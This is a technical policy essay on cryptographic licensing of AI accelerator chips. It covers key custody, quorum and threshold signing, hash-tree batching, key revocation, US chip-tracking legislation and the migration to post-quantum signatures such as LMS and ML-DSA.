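A chip cannot check whether the person using the signing key has any right to it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) concludes that whoever holds the license signing key "is the governance authority". The paper's own proposal shows why. People affected by an AI agent would vote on whether it may keep running by spending a special currency for or against it. To favor broad support over wealth, the scheme adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares each total. Five supporters who spend 4 each would therefore count for (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who spends 36 would count for 36. If support wins by a set margin, the result becomes a signed license for a limited amount of computing.

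The chip checks the signature but cannot check the vote. A custodian could therefore sign without a vote, or refuse to sign after one. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a group of stakeholder representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent could hold the key.

A manufacturer would be the easiest custodian to set up, because it already signs firmware and has records of its customers. But it would lose sales by refusing licenses. A government could decide which licenses to grant and leave the signing to the manufacturer, but the manufacturer could then sign licenses that the government had refused, unless the government held part of the key.

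In at least some countries, a national regulator answers to courts and a legislature. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *Part III* of the FlexHEG reports that licenses for individual devices would give a government substantially more power over their users, which it could abuse. Foreign owners would have even less protection. A French company whose chips needed licenses from Washington could lose the use of them in a trade dispute.

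An international body might be more acceptable to countries that distrust each other. Aarne and Petrie expect FlexHEG would need one to set standards and oversee factories, with observers from each major bloc. If the body also held the key, the government of whichever country hosted its HSMs could seize them or cut them off. In a quorum, several parties hold separate keys or shares of one key, and a set number of them must cooperate to sign.

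| Custodian | Whom others must trust | Likely abuse | How it could lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The company, its staff and its home government | Licensing a profitable customer that should be refused | An insider copies the key |
| National regulator | One government and its successors | Cutting off foreign rivals or domestic critics | Hackers or a later government take over |
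| International body | Its staff, its host and its leading members | Serving the members that pay for it | The host seizes the HSMs, or members deadlock |
| Quorum | Enough members to keep signing, and enough to refuse improper requests | Withholding signatures to win concessions | Thieves reach several members, or several stop taking part |

### Several signatures or one joint signature

A chip can enforce a quorum by storing a verification key for each member and counting valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that does this for FlexHEG updates. It skips signers who are not on its list or have already been counted, checks each remaining signature, and accepts the update as soon as it has enough valid ones. Without the rule about repeats, one member could approve an update alone by submitting the same signature several times.

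A security block that required signatures from three of five members would store 2,560 bits of keys instead of 512. At about one transistor per bit of mask ROM, the keys in 10,000 blocks would take up 26 million transistors, or 0.03% of those in an H100. Checking three signatures on a 256-bit curve would take about 100 milliseconds at 100 MHz instead of 34. The members would also have to produce three times as many signatures in total.

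Threshold signing enforces the quorum outside the chip. Each member holds a share of one signing key, and enough members together produce one ordinary signature, so the chip needs only one verification key and one signature check.

The shares can be points on a straight line. On the small curve used earlier, the signing key is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 19. If the randomly chosen slope is 3, the three members receive 10, 13 and 16, the values of 7 + 3*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. Any two points determine the line, so members 1 and 2 could recover the key as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. A single share reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line through that share.

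If the members reassembled the key to use it, however, whoever did so could keep a copy. Threshold signing avoids this. It is simplest with Schnorr signatures, a family that includes EdDSA, because their signing equation is a simple sum:

*s* = *k* + *cd* modulo *n*

Here *c* is a hash that covers the license and the point *R* = *kG*. Suppose members 1 and 2 sign. Member 1 doubles its share of 10, which leaves 1, and member 2 takes the negative of its share of 13, which leaves 6. These pieces add up to the key, 7. The members pick secret numbers 2 and 3 and exchange the points 2*G* and 3*G*, which add up to *R* = 5*G*. If *c* is 10, they send:

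Member 1: 2 + 10 × 1 = 12

Member 2: 3 + 10 × 6 = 63, which leaves 6

The sum is *s* = 18. A chip would check that *sG* equals *R* + *cQ*, and both sides equal (5, 16). Neither member has revealed its piece of the key. Real protocols add steps to stop a dishonest member from choosing its numbers after seeing the others'.

ECDSA makes this harder because its equation multiplies the signing key by the inverse of *k*, and each member holds only a piece of each. Threshold protocols for ECDSA exist, but they require more messages between the members. A designer who expects a quorum to sign might therefore choose EdDSA for the blocks.

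Separate signatures show exactly who approved a license, unlike a joint signature. However, a joint signature lets the members issue new key shares when the membership changes without altering any chip, as long as former members destroy their old shares. If one member generates the key and hands out the shares, that member has had the whole key. The members can avoid this by generating their shares jointly.

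### How many members must agree

Aarne and Petrie propose a way to approve changes to the rules that FlexHEG devices enforce. In their basic version, every approver, meaning a major state or bloc, must sign each change, so the others cannot impose rules on any one of them. Each set of rules expires after perhaps three months, and devices then lock unless their owners have installed a newer one. A majority of approvers can extend the current rules, so a single approver cannot shut down the whole system by refusing to sign.

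Approvers could still abuse this arrangement. With three approvers, two could threaten to let the third's devices expire. If one approver could grant an extension alone, it could sign stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, to prevent conflicting approvals, but leave the details to further research.

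One proposal is to let any one of several major states sign a chip's license. A chip would then stop working only if all of those states refused to license it. But anyone who stole one state's key could unlock every chip. The rule would also defeat another proposed use of licenses, disabling chips that a government reports as lost, because a government that had hidden the chips could license them itself.

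If a license needs *k* signatures from *n* members, *k* stolen keys are enough to unlock the chips, and *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to stop them. With five members:

| Signatures needed | Stolen keys that unlock the chips | Refusals that stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns add up to six, so better protection against theft means worse protection against a refusal. (Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes needed to block a decision as *n* − *k*, which is one too few, since a single opponent cannot block a decision that needs only four votes out of five.) A member with a veto would be especially dangerous if it had already found a way around the licensing on its own chips, because it could then stop everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

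No committee could discuss each license separately, so the members would agree on a list of permitted customers or chips, and their computers would sign every request that matched it. Each member should keep its own copy of the list, because an attacker who altered a single shared copy could get valid signatures from every member without stealing a key.

### Two billion signatures a day

Petrie's estimate of the risk of a repeated nonce assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day. The authorizer would have to produce

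10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 2 = 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> signatures a day

or about 23,000 a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the number in Petrie's area estimate, it would be 230,000 a second.

A few of the fastest HSMs could handle the average signing load for 1,000 blocks per chip. Thales, a large HSM maker, advertises more than 20,000 elliptic-curve operations a second for its fastest models. At 16 bytes per nonce and 64 bytes per signature, the authorizer would receive 32 gigabytes of nonces a day and send out 128 gigabytes of signatures.

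A key that signs 23,000 times a second has to be online, so it can't be protected the way companies that certify the identity of websites protect their most important keys. Those companies keep the keys in machines with no network connection, and several employees meet to switch a machine on when there is something to sign.

Staff could carry the nonces on a drive to an offline machine twice a day. But nobody could review a billion requests by hand, so the machine would have to sign whatever list it received. Signing them all would take 12 hours at 23,000 signatures a second, and a chip that restarted in the meantime would have to wait for the next delivery.

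### One signature for many nonces

A hash tree would greatly reduce the number of signatures. The authorizer hashes every nonce, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, called the root, is left. It then signs the root. For four nonces A, B, C and D, with H as the hash function:

*P* = H(H(A), H(B))

*S* = H(H(C), H(D))

root = H(*P*, *S*)

The block that generated C receives H(D), *P* and the signature. It hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get *S*, combines that with *P* to get the root, and checks the signature on the root. A block whose nonce was not in the tree could not use the license, because it would be infeasible to find hashes that lead from its nonce to that root.

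Each doubling of the number of nonces adds one more hash for the block to compute and 32 bytes to the license:

| Nonces under one root | Signatures a day | Extra hashes per check | Size of hashes and signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tree) | 2 billion | 0 | 64 bytes |
| 1,000 (one chip) | 2 million | 10 | 384 bytes |
| 1.4 million (one minute of requests) | 1,440 | 21 | 736 bytes |
| 1 billion (half a day of requests) | 2 | 30 | 1,024 bytes |

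Even if each hash took 50,000 clock cycles on the block's small processor, 30 hashes would take 1.5 million cycles, less than half the time of the signature check. The block already needs a hash function, so the extra area would be small.

With only two signatures a day, the key could stay offline. A quorum could meet for each signature, and slow threshold protocols would no longer be a problem. But a single signature would license the whole fleet, so each member should rebuild the tree from its own approved list before signing. A chip that restarted might have to wait up to 12 hours for the next signature. Signing every minute would shorten the wait but require keeping the key online.

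The owner's hardware could build the tree for each chip, which would cut the outgoing message from 16 kilobytes to a single 32-byte root. However, the authorizer could not see how many nonces were under that root, so a smuggler could include nonces from many chips. The blocks could prevent this by rejecting any license with more than ten hashes, since a tree of depth ten holds at most 1,024 nonces.

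### License length and outages

If the authorizer's service fails, every chip that depends on it begins to run down its allowance. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, and backup channels such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. The messages for 1,000 chips would fit on a memory stick, with 16 megabytes of nonces going out and 64 megabytes of signatures coming back.

Longer licenses help honest owners through outages of the authorizer's service, but they also let banned owners keep using their chips for longer. Suppose each chip starts with three days of allowance and receives one more day's worth every day. It always has at least two days left when an outage begins, so a two-day outage does no harm. However, the chip can also keep working at full speed for two to three days after the authorizer decides to stop it. A chip loses its reserve when it restarts, so an owner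 who lost power during an outage would have to wait for the service to return.

Afterward, all the affected chips would need licenses at once. A million restarted chips would need a billion signatures, which would take 12 hours at the normal rate. Restoring them within an hour would take 280,000 signatures a second, or 280 a second with one hash tree per chip. If an H100 costs $30,000 and lasts five years, leaving a million of them idle wastes about $16 million of hardware a day, not counting the value of the lost work.

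Petrie and Aarne note that frequent renewals burden operators, especially those who keep their machines off outside networks. They suggest bringing licenses in through data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. This would work only for blocks that count licenses, since blocks that use random nonces have to send each nonce out.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia's August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a hardwired kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and the company says a kill switch would be a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. It compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia does support monitoring software that customers know about and agree to.

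Some of Nvidia's criticism does not apply to Petrie's design. Owners would know about the security blocks, which would not respond to a remote "off" command. Aarne and Petrie also want enforcement only in specialized AI accelerators, not in every graphics chip. But data-center accelerators do medical and scientific work too, and they would need a new license every few days. Withholding one would have the same result as an "off" command, only a few days later.

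Nvidia also compares kill switches to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The government kept a copy of each chip's secret key, split between two agencies, so it could decrypt messages when legally authorized. A license signing key gives no access to an owner's data, so its theft would not expose anyone's messages. Clipper's best-known technical flaw is more relevant to licensing. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could get past a 16-bit check, which has only 65,536 possible values, and encrypt messages that the government could not read.

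The objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer, because the signing key is one. Quorums and batch keys reduce the risk but do not remove it. Nvidia's customers already depend on a similar key, since anyone who stole the company's firmware key could sign firmware that disabled their chips. But an owner can decline a firmware update, whereas a licensed chip stops working if it does not receive new license messages.

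### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposes a different kind of control. It would require checks on where exported AI chips are. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at short notice, because owners could otherwise move evidence before the inspectors arrive.

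The strictest option would have a chip signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

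Nvidia has since begun tracking some chips itself. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that by the end of November the company was requiring specialized cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are.

In November 2026, lawmakers were negotiating whether to include the Act in the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text released on December 8 would require businesses to track their chips. The article does not name the Act, but the requirement closely matches the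 Act's purpose. As of December 8, the House had not voted on the bill.

A location check shows the government where a chip is or was, but a chip that fails it keeps running unless someone intervenes. A license controls whether the chip runs but does not show where it is. The defense bill mentions licenses for remote access to AI chips, but these are legal permits from the Commerce Department, not messages that a chip checks.

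Foster plans to go further by introducing a separate bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. Someone would have to verify the license before the chip could connect. If the chip checked the licenses, Congress would have to decide who holds the signing key.

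## Replacing a compromised key or an outdated algorithm

The authorizer can move its signing key to a safer building or hand it to a successor, but it cannot remove a hardwired verification key from a chip. An accelerator may run for five years or more, and in that time someone could steal the signing key or find a way to calculate it.

Online systems recover from a stolen key by downloading a list of canceled keys. For devices without a network connection, Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* describes storing several keys in advance, so that the device can cancel one and use another. The manufacturer therefore has to decide at the start how many replacement keys to include.

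Recovery is harder for licensed chips because the owner may not want it to work. A smuggler with a stolen signing key would want the chip to keep accepting it, and can block a message cancelling the key as easily as an "off" command.

### Spare keys and revocation bits

Each block could have four verification keys in mask ROM and one antifuse per key. Writing an antifuse would permanently revoke its key. In 10,000 blocks, the four keys would take up about 20 million transistors, or 0.03% of those in an H100. If someone stole the first signing key, the authorizer could use the others to sign an order revoking it.

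The order would reach honest owners, who were not using forged licenses anyway, but never the diverted chips. OpenTitan acknowledges a similar limit, since its spare keys do not protect chips made before anyone knew of the theft.

Blocks that count their licenses could retire keys without being sent an instruction. At two licenses a day, a block uses 3,650 in five years, so it could accept the first key for the first 912 licenses, the second key for the next 912, and so on. A stolen first key could then license a new chip for at most 15 months, provided that every license granted the same fixed amount. The authorizer would need to keep several keys in use at once, because chips of different ages would accept different keys. Blocks that use random nonces keep no permanent count, so they could not retire keys this way.

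Revocation also creates a way to destroy chips. If any one key could revoke the others, a thief who stole one could lock the authorizer out. Requiring signatures from two other keys would prevent that, but whoever controlled all four keys could still revoke them all. Unlike withholding licenses, that would ruin the chip permanently. The designers could make the last key impossible to revoke, but then nothing could be done if it leaked.

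### How Caliptra and OpenTitan store their keys

Caliptra, an open-source security module for data-center chips, fits a long list of keys into very little permanent memory. It checks firmware instead of licenses, but a security block could use the same method. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for its permanent startup code, the fuses store one 384-bit hash. That hash covers two lists: hashes of up to four elliptic-curve keys, and hashes of up to 32 keys for LMS or four for ML-DSA, two methods that should resist quantum computers. The firmware brings the lists with it, along with the full keys and signatures. The startup code then does the following:

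1. Hash the two lists and compare the result with the fuses.
2. Check that the fuses have not revoked the chosen keys.
3. Hash each chosen key and compare it with its entry in the list.
4. Check the signatures.

Revocation uses separate fuses, with four bits for the elliptic-curve keys, 32 for LMS and four for ML-DSA. Four elliptic-curve keys and four ML-DSA keys need only 392 bits of fuses in total, whereas storing the keys in full would take about 86,000.

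Revocation bits need their own protection against errors. An ordinary error-correcting code stops matching when someone later sets more revocation bits, because the code's own 1s cannot return to 0. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* recommends keeping three copies of most revocation bits and treating a key as revoked if any copy reads 1. To use a stolen key after it has been revoked, an attacker would have to make all three copies misread as 0. However, a single bit that wrongly reads 1 revokes a good key. The copies also take up space, reducing the number of LMS revocation bits from 32 to 16 or fewer.

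OpenTitan has four slots for elliptic-curve keys and four for ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA. Each slot is blank, provisioned or revoked. In normal use, the first updatable stage of software needs a valid signature of each type, so an attacker would have to steal two signing keys. But a setting in one-time-programmable memory can turn off the ML-DSA check. On a licensed chip, the factory would have to lock that setting as carefully as the keys.

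### A root key that signs license keys

The signing key that matches the hardwired root key would sign certificates for license keys, which would sign the licenses. The root signing key could stay offline between certificates. Each block would check both the certificate and the license with the same circuit. On a 256-bit curve, the second check adds about 34 milliseconds at 100 MHz.

If someone stole a license key, the authorizer would certify a new one, but the old certificate would still work on a diverted chip. An expiry date would not help, because a block has no trusted clock. A minimum certificate number stored in antifuses would not help either, because the smuggler would never show the chip a newer certificate.

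The certificate can also limit the damage from a stolen license key by making the key valid only for certain chips, such as numbers 40,001 to 50,000. A thief could then use the key on 10,000 chips instead of a million, and the factory would not need separate masks for each batch. Every block would need a permanent chip ID to enforce the limit.

Anyone who stole the root key could certify license keys for every chip. The root's legitimate holder could do the same, so a government that kept the root and left daily licensing to a regulator could overrule the regulator at any time.

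Signing one hash tree for the whole fleet twice a day would remove much of the need for subordinate license keys, because the root key could sign the licenses itself and still stay offline. The subordinate keys would then be useful mainly for chips that restarted between signings.

### Quorums and batch keys

A thief who steals one key from a three-of-five quorum needs only two more. If the chip stores a separate key for each member, it has to revoke the stolen one. Three members could misuse the power to revoke keys by removing the other two, and each of the three would then have a veto.

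Recovering from a theft is much easier with joint signing, because the members can replace their shares without changing the chip. Once they have destroyed enough of the old shares, the stolen one is useless, even for running a diverted chip that never receives a message. The protection fails if thieves collect enough shares before the members replace them.

Petrie recommends a separate key for each batch of chips, which limits the number of chips exposed by a stolen key. The authorizer could go on licensing the other batches, but the affected chips would accept forged licenses until they wore out or inspectors found them.

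| Remedy | Effect on chips the authorizer can reach | Effect on diverted chips | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare keys with revocation bits | Switch to another key | Still accept the stolen key, unless they retire keys by count | Whoever controls enough keys to revoke the rest |
| Root key and license keys | Switch to a new license key | Still accept the stolen key, within its certificate's limits | The holder of the root key |
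| Quorum with separate keys | Revoke one member's key | Accept that key, but need two more | A majority that removes the minority |
| Quorum with joint signing | No change needed | The stolen share stops being useful | Members who leave someone out when they issue new shares |
| Separate batch keys | No repair for the affected batch | No repair for the affected batch | Nobody can revoke anything on the chip |

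All these remedies assume that the signature algorithm is sound. If someone learned to calculate ECDSA signing keys from verification keys, every spare, root and quorum key of that type would be compromised at once.

### The quantum threat to ECDSA

A quantum computer could make that calculation with Shor's algorithm, which finds repeating patterns. For an elliptic-curve key, the pattern is in the sums *aG* + *bQ*. On the earlier small curve with signing key 7, both 7*G* + 0*Q* and 0*G* + 1*Q* equal (0, 6). The sum stays the same whenever *a* falls by 7 and *b* rises by 1, and that 7 is the signing key. On a 256-bit curve, an ordinary computer would need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to find such a match.

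Estimates of the quantum computer required have continued to fall. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of error-corrected logical qubits for a 256-bit curve from 2,124, in an earlier design of the same kind, to 1,333 in *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation*, close to the March estimate described earlier. For machines built from movable atoms, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) puts the minimum number of physical qubits far below the March study's 500,000.

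*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that 2,330 logical qubits and 1.26 × 10<sup>11</sup> Toffoli gates are enough to break P-256, a standard 256-bit curve. This gate count is about 1,400 times the higher March figure, but it is a proven upper limit on the gates needed.

Future quantum computers already put encrypted messages at risk, because a spy can record the messages now and decrypt them later. Licenses are not yet at risk, because a forgery is useful only while the chips still run. But an attacker needs just one successful calculation to break each verification key, and those keys are public. If each batch of chips had its own key, an attacker with a slow quantum computer would have to repeat the calculation for every batch.

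### Migration dates

NIST's final transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), came out in October. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), it deprecates elliptic-curve methods at all approved key sizes after 2030. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that NIST will disallow them after 2035 and that US federal agencies have an earlier milestone of 2031 for digital signatures.

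Rules for US national security systems are stricter. FBK's *NIST, NCCoE, NSA*, a timeline from an Italian research institute, lists three dates:

- January 1, 2027: new purchases must comply with the National Security Agency's (NSA's) post-quantum rules.
- December 31, 2030: agencies must phase out equipment that cannot comply.
- December 31, 2031: the new algorithms become mandatory, with limited exceptions.

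These dates may move earlier. In early December 2026 the NSA urged operators to migrate faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), and NIST (2026) told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. NIST is also considering earlier deprecation (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*).

A licensing project started in January 2027 would ship its first chips between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, by the CNAS estimate of development time. A chip sold in 2031 and used for five years would still be checking licenses after the 2035 cutoff, so a US regulator could hardly approve a new design that relied on ECDSA alone.

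### What cryptanalysis found in 2026

AI models found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos model had found a weakness in HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering. HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, and that HAWK would need keys twice as large to be as secure as before. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model recovered working substitutes for two test signing keys in a few hours on one server. A separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK in a different way.

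HAWK's candidacy ended on July 29, a day after the attack's disclosure, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). SC Magazine UK reports that the attack does not extend to lattice cryptography in general, so it does not affect ML-DSA, which also relies on lattices. But a manufacturer that had hardwired HAWK as its only signature scheme could not have fixed its chips.

On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the lattice problems behind ML-DSA. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a review panel calculated the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations, which no computer could ever perform. The panel found no new attack for ordinary computers. It expects others to improve the quantum attack and advises combining methods based on different mathematics.

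On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). This result may concern ECDSA, but it is the least certain one because the companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to migrate their own systems by mid-2027 instead of several years later. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027, according to the newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026, *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*). Some former government experts told Johnson that such moves are meant more to prepare for uncertainty than to respond to a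 break.

No 2026 result appears to weaken hash-based signatures. They depend only on a hash function, which the security block already needs.

### Signatures made from hashes

LMS builds a signature out of chains of hashes. For each chain, the authorizer starts with a secret value and hashes it 15 times to produce a public end value. To sign the digit 6, the authorizer releases the value after six hashes, and the block hashes it nine more times to check that it matches the end value. A forger could hash the released value once more to sign a 7, so the signature includes a checksum that falls when the digits rise. Forging the lower checksum would require reversing a hash, which is infeasible.

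The authorizer can use each set of chains to sign only one license. If it used the same set to sign a 6 and later a 2, anyone could compute the values for every digit from 2 upward. An LMS key therefore combines many sets in a hash tree. Caliptra's version has 15 levels, so one key allows 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, signatures.

The authorizer in the million-chip example would use up such a key in less than two seconds if it signed a separate license for each chip, at 23,000 signatures a second. If it used one hash tree for the fleet and signed twice a day, the key would last almost 45 years.

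Backups are dangerous, though, because restoring an old copy of the signing key could make the authorizer reuse a set of chains. Giving each backup site its own LMS key would avoid this, and Caliptra's list has room for 32 keys.

SLH-DSA does not require the signer to keep count, but its signatures are several times larger. NIST has drafted further versions of SLH-DSA for keys that sign only a limited number of messages, according to its publications page, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*. A license authorizer that used hash trees would sign few enough messages to use such a key.

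### Sizes and area

The table compares ECDSA on a 256-bit curve with three post-quantum methods: ML-DSA-87, the smallest-signature version of SLH-DSA at its lowest security level, and the version of LMS in Caliptra. The area figures for these three are rough estimates based on the memory and arithmetic each check needs, not measurements of finished circuits.

| Method | Public key | Signature | Work to verify | Gates per block | Share of an H100 for 10,000 blocks |
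|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Two point multiplications | 17,000–23,000 | 0.9–1.2% |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | About 41,000 small multiplications and 310 hash steps | About 100,000 | About 5% |
| SLH-DSA | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | About 2,200 hash steps | 10,000–15,000 | 0.5–0.8% |
| LMS | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes | About 430 hash steps | 10,000–15,000 | 0.5–0.8% |

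An ML-DSA verifier is large because of its working memory. It calculates with lists of 256 numbers, each 23 bits long. A block that read the signature once would need to hold about ten lists, or 59,000 bits. At six transistors per bit, that is about 350,000 transistors, roughly four to five times as many as in a whole ECDSA verifier. If the chip sent the signature to the block eight times, the block would need to hold only about three lists, and 10,000 blocks would take up perhaps 2% of an H100. But the block would have to hash each copy to check that nobody had changed it between readings.

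The hash-based methods need little memory because a block can process the signature as it arrives, but they take longer. At 100 MHz and 50,000 clock cycles per hash step, the cautious figure used earlier for a small processor, an LMS check would take about 0.2 seconds and an SLH-DSA check about 1.1 seconds. Either is fast enough for a block that renews its license twice a day.

### Storing a hash of a large key

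A full ML-DSA-87 key is 20,736 bits long, and a 384-bit hash of it is 54 times smaller. For 10,000 blocks, the full keys would take up about 207 million bits of mask ROM, or 0.26% of an H100's transistors, while the hashes would take up less than 0.005%.

The difference matters more with antifuses. Without hashes, the factory would have to write around 100 million of them per chip. At the failure rate assumed earlier, one write in ten million, the average chip would have ten errors, and almost no chips would work. With hashes, about one chip in six would have an error, which is still a high rate.

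In exchange, the owner has to send the full 2,592-byte key with the license, and each block has to hash the key before using it. The hashing adds almost no work, because an ML-DSA check already includes a hash of the public key. Sending the key also adds little overhead if every block uses the same one, since the chip can receive it once and pass it to all of them.

Separate signatures are a bigger burden, because two billion ML-DSA-87 signatures a day would total about 9 terabytes, compared with 128 gigabytes for ECDSA. A hash tree also solves this problem.

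### Sharing a few larger verifiers

A designer who wanted ML-DSA without giving up 5% of the chip could use 100 verifiers that serve 100 blocks each and together take up only 0.05% of an H100. But if each verifier just sent its blocks a signal to accept a license, an attacker would have 100 targets instead of 10,000. By the earlier estimate for circuit editing, cutting or rewiring 100 connections would cost about $3,300 per chip instead of $330,000. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $33 million, well within the budget of the $1 billion project that Petrie's design is meant to stop.

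If each block needed approval from three verifiers, a single fault would be less useful, but the attacker would still have only 100 circuits to defeat. The verifiers could also authenticate their approvals with secret keys, but that would put secrets back on the chip.

Shared verifiers are safer if each block also keeps its own ECDSA or LMS check and runs only when both that check and a shared ML-DSA verifier approve the license. An attacker who broke the blocks' own signature method would still have to defeat 100 verifiers on every chip, and one who disabled the verifiers would still face 10,000 independent checks. However, a fault in one verifier could stop 100 blocks and make an honest owner's chip useless.

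Using ECDSA in half the blocks and LMS in the other half would be simpler, because each block would need only one small verifier. Forging licenses for one half would leave the other half locked. This protects the chip only if useful work requires both halves. If the chip accepted a license signed by either method, an attacker would need to break only the weaker one.

By these estimates, LMS with a hash tree is the best fit for the individual blocks. It needs no more area than ECDSA, and the authorizer would sign so rarely that the limit on signatures would hardly matter. The main new risk is that the authorizer could use the same set of chains twice, which it must never do.
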